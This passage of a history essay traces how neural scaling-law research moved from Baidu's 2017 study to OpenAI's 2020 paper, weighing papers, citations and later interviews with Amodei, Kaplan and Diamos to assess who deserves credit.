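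On real text, changing how the network's initial values and learning rates were scaled moved the model-size exponent from about 0.35 to about 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with an exponent fixed by general mechanisms or by the data alone. But these networks were tiny, and Liu and Gore expect their exponents only in large, well-trained models that make confident predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether either explanation holds for the models that laboratories now train.

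## How the work passed from Baidu to OpenAI, and who is credited

Baidu's 2017 study had nine authors and OpenAI's 2020 paper had ten, with none in common. But some researchers worked at both companies, and Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu study perhaps the closest to their own. It is harder to establish how much their work drew on it. The papers show who worked where and who cited whom, but most of what is known about how the idea passed from Baidu to OpenAI comes from interviews that the participants gave years later, and they got some of the dates wrong.

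### What the papers show

| Researcher | At Baidu | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-wrote *Deep Speech 2* (2015) | Guided the 2020 scaling paper and co-wrote its follow-up |
| Rewon Child | Co-wrote a 2017 comparison of speech recognisers | Helped build the Transformer code for the 2020 paper |
| Heewoo Jun | Co-wrote the 2017 scaling study | Co-wrote the follow-up of October 2020 |
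| Greg Diamos | Co-wrote *Deep Speech 2* and the 2017 scaling study | No part in either scaling paper |

Amodei is the most important link between the two labs. He had trained in physics and then biology, and *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory didn't know what to do with his application. Diamos, an early member of the team, looked at code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014. He later spent ten months at Google Brain and joined OpenAI in 2016, so he must have left Baidu by early 2016, more than a year and a half before Baidu's scaling study came out.

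He was therefore at the company for the speech work that produced Baidu's first published power law, but had left by the time the team published the study that extended the result to other fields. Hestness and colleagues cite the speech result, from *Deep Speech 2*, as "Amodei et al. (2016)". That paper lists its authors alphabetically, so his name coming first doesn't show that he led the work or how much of it he did.

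Child was publishing at Baidu in the same year as the scaling study. He co-wrote the 2017 comparison, and Hestness and colleagues modelled their second speech recogniser on designs from it. At OpenAI, he worked on the optimised Transformer code with Tom Brown, Scott Gray and Alec Radford. This code was essential to running the experiments, but the paper's list of contributions does not connect him with the analysis.

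Jun is the only one of Baidu's nine authors on either of OpenAI's 2020 scaling papers. He is on the second, by Henighan and colleagues, which came out nine months after the first. His authorship shows that knowledge of the Baidu study reached OpenAI's scaling group at some point, but it doesn't explain how the project began. In the first paper, Kaplan and colleagues thank eleven people for discussions and comments on drafts, and none of Baidu's nine authors is among them.

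The 2017 study cites *Deep Speech 2*. The 2020 paper cites the 2017 study but not *Deep Speech 2*, although Amodei was an author of both papers. Kaplan and colleagues' comments on the 2017 study show that they had read it by January 2020, but not whether they read it before planning their experiments or only when writing them up.

### How OpenAI's project began

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research with Sam McCandlish, was a professor at Johns Hopkins University. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, he spent the first 15 years of his career as a theoretical physicist. He had worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory, and was at first sceptical when friends told him that AI was becoming important.

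In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) told students and young founders that the project came from asking "the dumbest possible question". People in the 2010s kept saying that big data was important, so he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. Others had noticed that larger models performed better, and he asked how much better. He also remembered meeting brilliant researchers who said that learning converged exponentially, and asking whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

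Baidu had published answers to some of these questions, at least for data, by the end of 2017. Kaplan did not mention this when he told the story, but the omission proves little, because the talk was short and a physicist new to the field could easily have asked such basic questions without knowing that anyone had answered them. The 2020 paper answered his question about big data with "Big models may be more important than big data." This conclusion followed from the rule for dividing a compute budget, which DeepMind later corrected.

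Kaplan and McCandlish's batch-size paper of December 2018 is a better guide to what they had in mind. Its broader aim was to understand how learning scales with compute and data, so they had written down the general question more than a year before the scaling laws came out.

Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which later published a conversation among its co-founders that adds other details. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, though the context often identifies them. Amodei remembers showing Kaplan results from AI models until Kaplan agreed that they were very general. Another speaker, evidently Kaplan, thinks he helped recruit "Sam", presumably McCandlish.

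One of the founders says the scaling work took place in the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help others take both the trends and safety seriously. It also wanted to make language models capable enough to learn from human feedback, which the existing ones were not. Hestness and colleagues had been thinking about products. They wanted to estimate how much data and computation it would take to improve on the best existing systems, and their paper begins by explaining how better models lead more people to use a product. OpenAI's interest in forecasting may help explain why its researchers plotted compute on its own axis, since its 2018 chart had already tracked compute as a sign of where AI was heading.

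Kaplan's background in physics affected the style of the research more than its mathematics. He said in the 2025 talk that physics had taught him to look for the largest trends and make them as precise as possible, and that he had not literally applied quantum field theory to AI. The 2020 paper compares its laws to the ideal gas law, which holds regardless of the details of individual molecules. The researchers end by hoping for a "statistical mechanics" that would explain the "thermodynamics" they had observed. Kaplan made the same comparison in an interview with Murphy (2023), *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan*, reasoning that networks and datasets are so large that their overall behaviour becomes predictable.

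Physicists had applied statistical mechanics to learning curves around 1990. Hestness and colleagues, a team of engineers at Baidu, cite several of these papers, including the one by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI cite none of them, although a physicist led their team.

Two of Kaplan's later remarks also echo the Baidu study. He said in 2025 that he mostly used scaling laws to find out whether something had gone wrong in training, a use Hestness and colleagues had recommended in 2017. He also called a better slope the "holy grail", because it would give a developer a growing advantage as compute increased, and the Baidu team had hoped for one too. Anyone with a reliable straight line would probably think of both ideas, so the similarities are poor evidence that he borrowed them. They do show that Baidu's researchers already understood much of how such a line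 could be used.

### What Diamos remembers

Diamos traces the discovery to one colleague's plot in *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), a podcast by the software company Nutanix. Around 2014 and 2015, the laboratory was applying deep learning to the voice search on Baidu's website. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the team, systematically varied all the system's settings and recorded the results. One of his plots seemed to show a simple relationship between the system's accuracy, the size of the network and the amount of recorded speech.

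After the speech project succeeded, Diamos took over a group of about 40 researchers and had to decide what to work on. He thought Engel's plot was the most interesting thing he had seen, so he set out to test whether it was real. The group spent about a year trying to reproduce it with images, other speech recognisers and language models, and "absolutely could not break it".

Most of this agrees with the published record. *Deep Speech 2* includes a table of error rates for different amounts of data, and the 2017 study covers the fields that Diamos lists, along with translation. Engel was an author of the first paper but not the second. But the table can't be exactly the plot that Diamos remembers, because the network stayed the same size for every amount of data.

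Diamos thought the scaling paper came out in 2016, but it came out in December 2017. The date matters because an earlier one would put the study much closer to Amodei's time at Baidu. Diamos also said that he eventually understood why the relationship holds and that a theoretical explanation exists. Neither the Baidu team nor the OpenAI team had one when they published.

He also claimed that Amodei "really got it", meaning that Amodei grasped what the relationship implied, and that Amodei took the idea into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Amodei could certainly have seen Engel's plot, or others like it, while he worked on speech at Baidu. But if the year of replication led directly to the 2017 paper, most of it took place after Amodei had left, and he would have learned of the results from former colleagues or from the paper itself.

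### What Amodei remembers

In late 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that speech recognisers at Baidu kept improving as he made them larger, gave them more data and trained them for longer (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said that he and his colleagues noticed the pattern informally, but that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days".

He had given more detail to another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, in August 2023. His experiments were very simple. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, or added new data and repeated it fewer times. He called his success something like beginner's luck and partly credited the assignment. Baidu had plenty of recordings and GPUs and wanted the best speech recogniser it could get, whereas a postdoctoral researcher would have felt pressure to invent something clever. At first he assumed the pattern applied only to speech.

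Kantrowitz quotes Amodei as saying that the laboratory's speech paper affected him strongly because he saw "very smooth trends". This can be true even though Amodei told Fridman he hadn't measured anything precisely, since the laboratory published measurements and he may have been talking to Fridman only about his own experiments. Hannun and colleagues shared the general expectation and published it in *Deep Speech* a month after Amodei arrived.

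By Amodei's account, several things then persuaded him that the pattern was general. Shortly before OpenAI was founded, he met Ilya Sutskever, one of its co-founders, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." At OpenAI, Amodei saw the same pattern in robotics and in systems that played the video game Dota. GPT-1, Radford's model, convinced him about language. It learned to predict text and could then adapt to many other tasks with a little extra training. Almost unlimited text was available, and predicting it well seemed to require many kinds of knowledge.

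Amodei wrote his view down in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in early 2026 to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It covered AI in general, including robotics and games, and held that clever new methods matter much less than a short list of basic factors. He thought there were seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
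3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep improving the model at very large scale, such as predicting the next word
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable

The 2020 paper measured the effect of the first, second and fourth of these factors. It also measured the effect of model size, which Amodei did not recall as a separate item in the list. As he describes it, the memo lists the factors that matter but gives no formula or exponent. It is therefore evidence that someone at OpenAI expected scaling to work before the 2020 experiments, but it contains no prediction of their specific results.

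The memo's date is uncertain. Amodei told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He added that Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which also argues for general methods that use more computation, appeared a couple of years later. Sutton published it in March 2019, which would fit 2017 better. Amodei may be thinking of when he first saw GPT-1's results inside OpenAI, which he told Fridman was in 2017.

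The memo came before the scaling paper on either date. It also preceded Baidu's December 2017 study if it was written earlier that year, but followed the study by about six months if it was written in mid-2018.

Amodei also gives different dates for becoming convinced. He told Fridman that scaling "really clicked" for him sometime between 2014 and 2017. But when an investor asked what had made him confident, he named GPT-2 (Amodei and Midha, 2023, *Improving AI*). Given five examples of English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 would try to translate a sixth. The translations were terrible, but he saw no reason why larger models wouldn't do better. In the 2026 interview, he said that when he first saw "the scaling" in 2019, he thought there was about a 50% chance it would lead to extremely capable AI.

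These statements may describe different degrees of belief, since someone can favour a hypothesis for years and still give it even odds. Amodei's memories support the claim that his experience at Baidu influenced him, and Diamos agrees, but these recollections can't show how much of the 2020 paper's design came from that experience, from Kaplan's questions or from the team's earlier work on batch size.

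### The competing claims

Several groups have a reasonable claim to have discovered scaling laws, because the phrase can mean several things.

| What counts as the discovery | Who has the strongest claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Showing in theory that error can fall as a power law in the number of examples | Learning theorists, including David Haussler | from 1988 |
| Fitting such a curve to a neural network and using it to predict a larger training run | Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs | 1993 |
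| Measuring power laws in data across several fields, including neural language models | Hestness and colleagues at Baidu | December 2017 |
| Giving one formula for the effects of model size and data | Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT | September 2019 |
| Relating a language model's loss to the compute used to train it | Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI | January 2020 |

If the essential step is predicting the results of a large training run from small ones, researchers at Bell Labs took it 27 years before OpenAI. But they studied digit-reading networks of fixed size and did not set out to show that the same kind of curve holds for images, speech and language.

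Theorists have an even earlier claim to the power law. Hestness and colleagues trace it to bounds on error that Haussler and others derived in the late 1980s, before the better-known work by physicists. But the small exponents that make language models so expensive to improve came from measurement rather than theory.

These early claims concern who was first, and there is little sign that the earlier work influenced Baidu or OpenAI. Hestness and colleagues review the theory at length but omit the Bell Labs study from their survey of earlier measurements. Kaplan and colleagues cite neither the theory nor the Bell Labs study. As far as the citations show, Baidu rediscovered the Bell Labs method, and OpenAI's researchers traced their subject back only to 2001.

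Baidu's claim to credit is strongest if the discovery is that such curves are a general feature of deep learning. Hestness and colleagues concluded that in many real applications, simply enlarging the training set and the model would probably improve accuracy in a predictable way. This conclusion, published more than two years before OpenAI's paper, is close to what people now call the scaling hypothesis. Hestness and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had measured these trends before across a broad range of applications and models, and they credited earlier work on single applications, including their own laboratory's.

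Diamos went further, telling Nutanix that the relationship amounted to "a repeatable recipe for intelligence". The 2017 paper doesn't support a claim that strong, because it has no scaling law for compute and doesn't show how to divide a fixed compute budget.

Rosenfeld's claim to credit is narrower but very solid, because his group published its joint formula first. Kaplan recalls that his team was already looking at trends over many orders of magnitude in 2019. That is consistent with OpenAI's footnote saying it had finished before Rosenfeld's paper appeared, though it doesn't establish the month. The simplest reading is that the two groups worked independently.

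The best argument for crediting OpenAI is that its paper turned scattered regularities into a method that a laboratory could use to choose a model size and estimate the result before committing the money. OpenAI then used the method for GPT-3, investing more than any earlier group had to test its law. According to Kantrowitz, the company gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its compute for the model, and the loss came out close to the predicted curve.

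The word "usable" needs some qualification, because OpenAI's advice on model size was wrong at large budgets. By 2023 Amodei himself was giving Midha the corrected rule, that data and model size should each grow as the square root of compute. Komatsuzaki had also compared language models at equal compute before OpenAI did, but he didn't fit a law relating loss to compute, so OpenAI's claim to that part still holds.

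Amodei states the claim more broadly. He told Fridman that the early 2020 paper was where "we first showed it for language". This is correct if he meant his own group's first such paper, but not if he meant the first by anyone, because Baidu had shown in 2017 that language models scale predictably with data.

Kantrowitz reports that after Baidu had its results, disputes over control of the technology broke out there and many of its researchers left. OpenAI kept its scaling group together long enough to train GPT-3. This difference may be part of the reason people associate scaling laws with OpenAI, regardless of who measured what first.

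### How later writers assign the credit

Research papers tend to credit different groups for different parts of the work. Henighan and colleagues begin with a list of recent work suggesting that the benefits of scale are predictable, with Baidu's study first, Rosenfeld's second and OpenAI's own papers later. The order is chronological, but the list gives the earlier groups more prominence than the January paper did, where they appeared only near the end. Jun's role as a co-author may partly explain the change, though it isn't clear from the introduction who wrote it.

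Jones still gives the fairest short account, crediting Baidu for data, Rosenfeld's group for model size and OpenAI for compute, but leaves out the Bell Labs work.

Biographies and interviews more often credit one person. The Hertz Foundation, which once gave Kaplan a fellowship, says that his research on scaling laws "revolutionized the AI industry". Kantrowitz traces the laws to Amodei's early work at Baidu, and Diamos credits Engel. Amodei told Fridman that Sutskever might have been the first to believe that larger models would keep getting better, though such a belief is much harder to date than a measurement. He also mentioned Sutton and the essayist Gwern.
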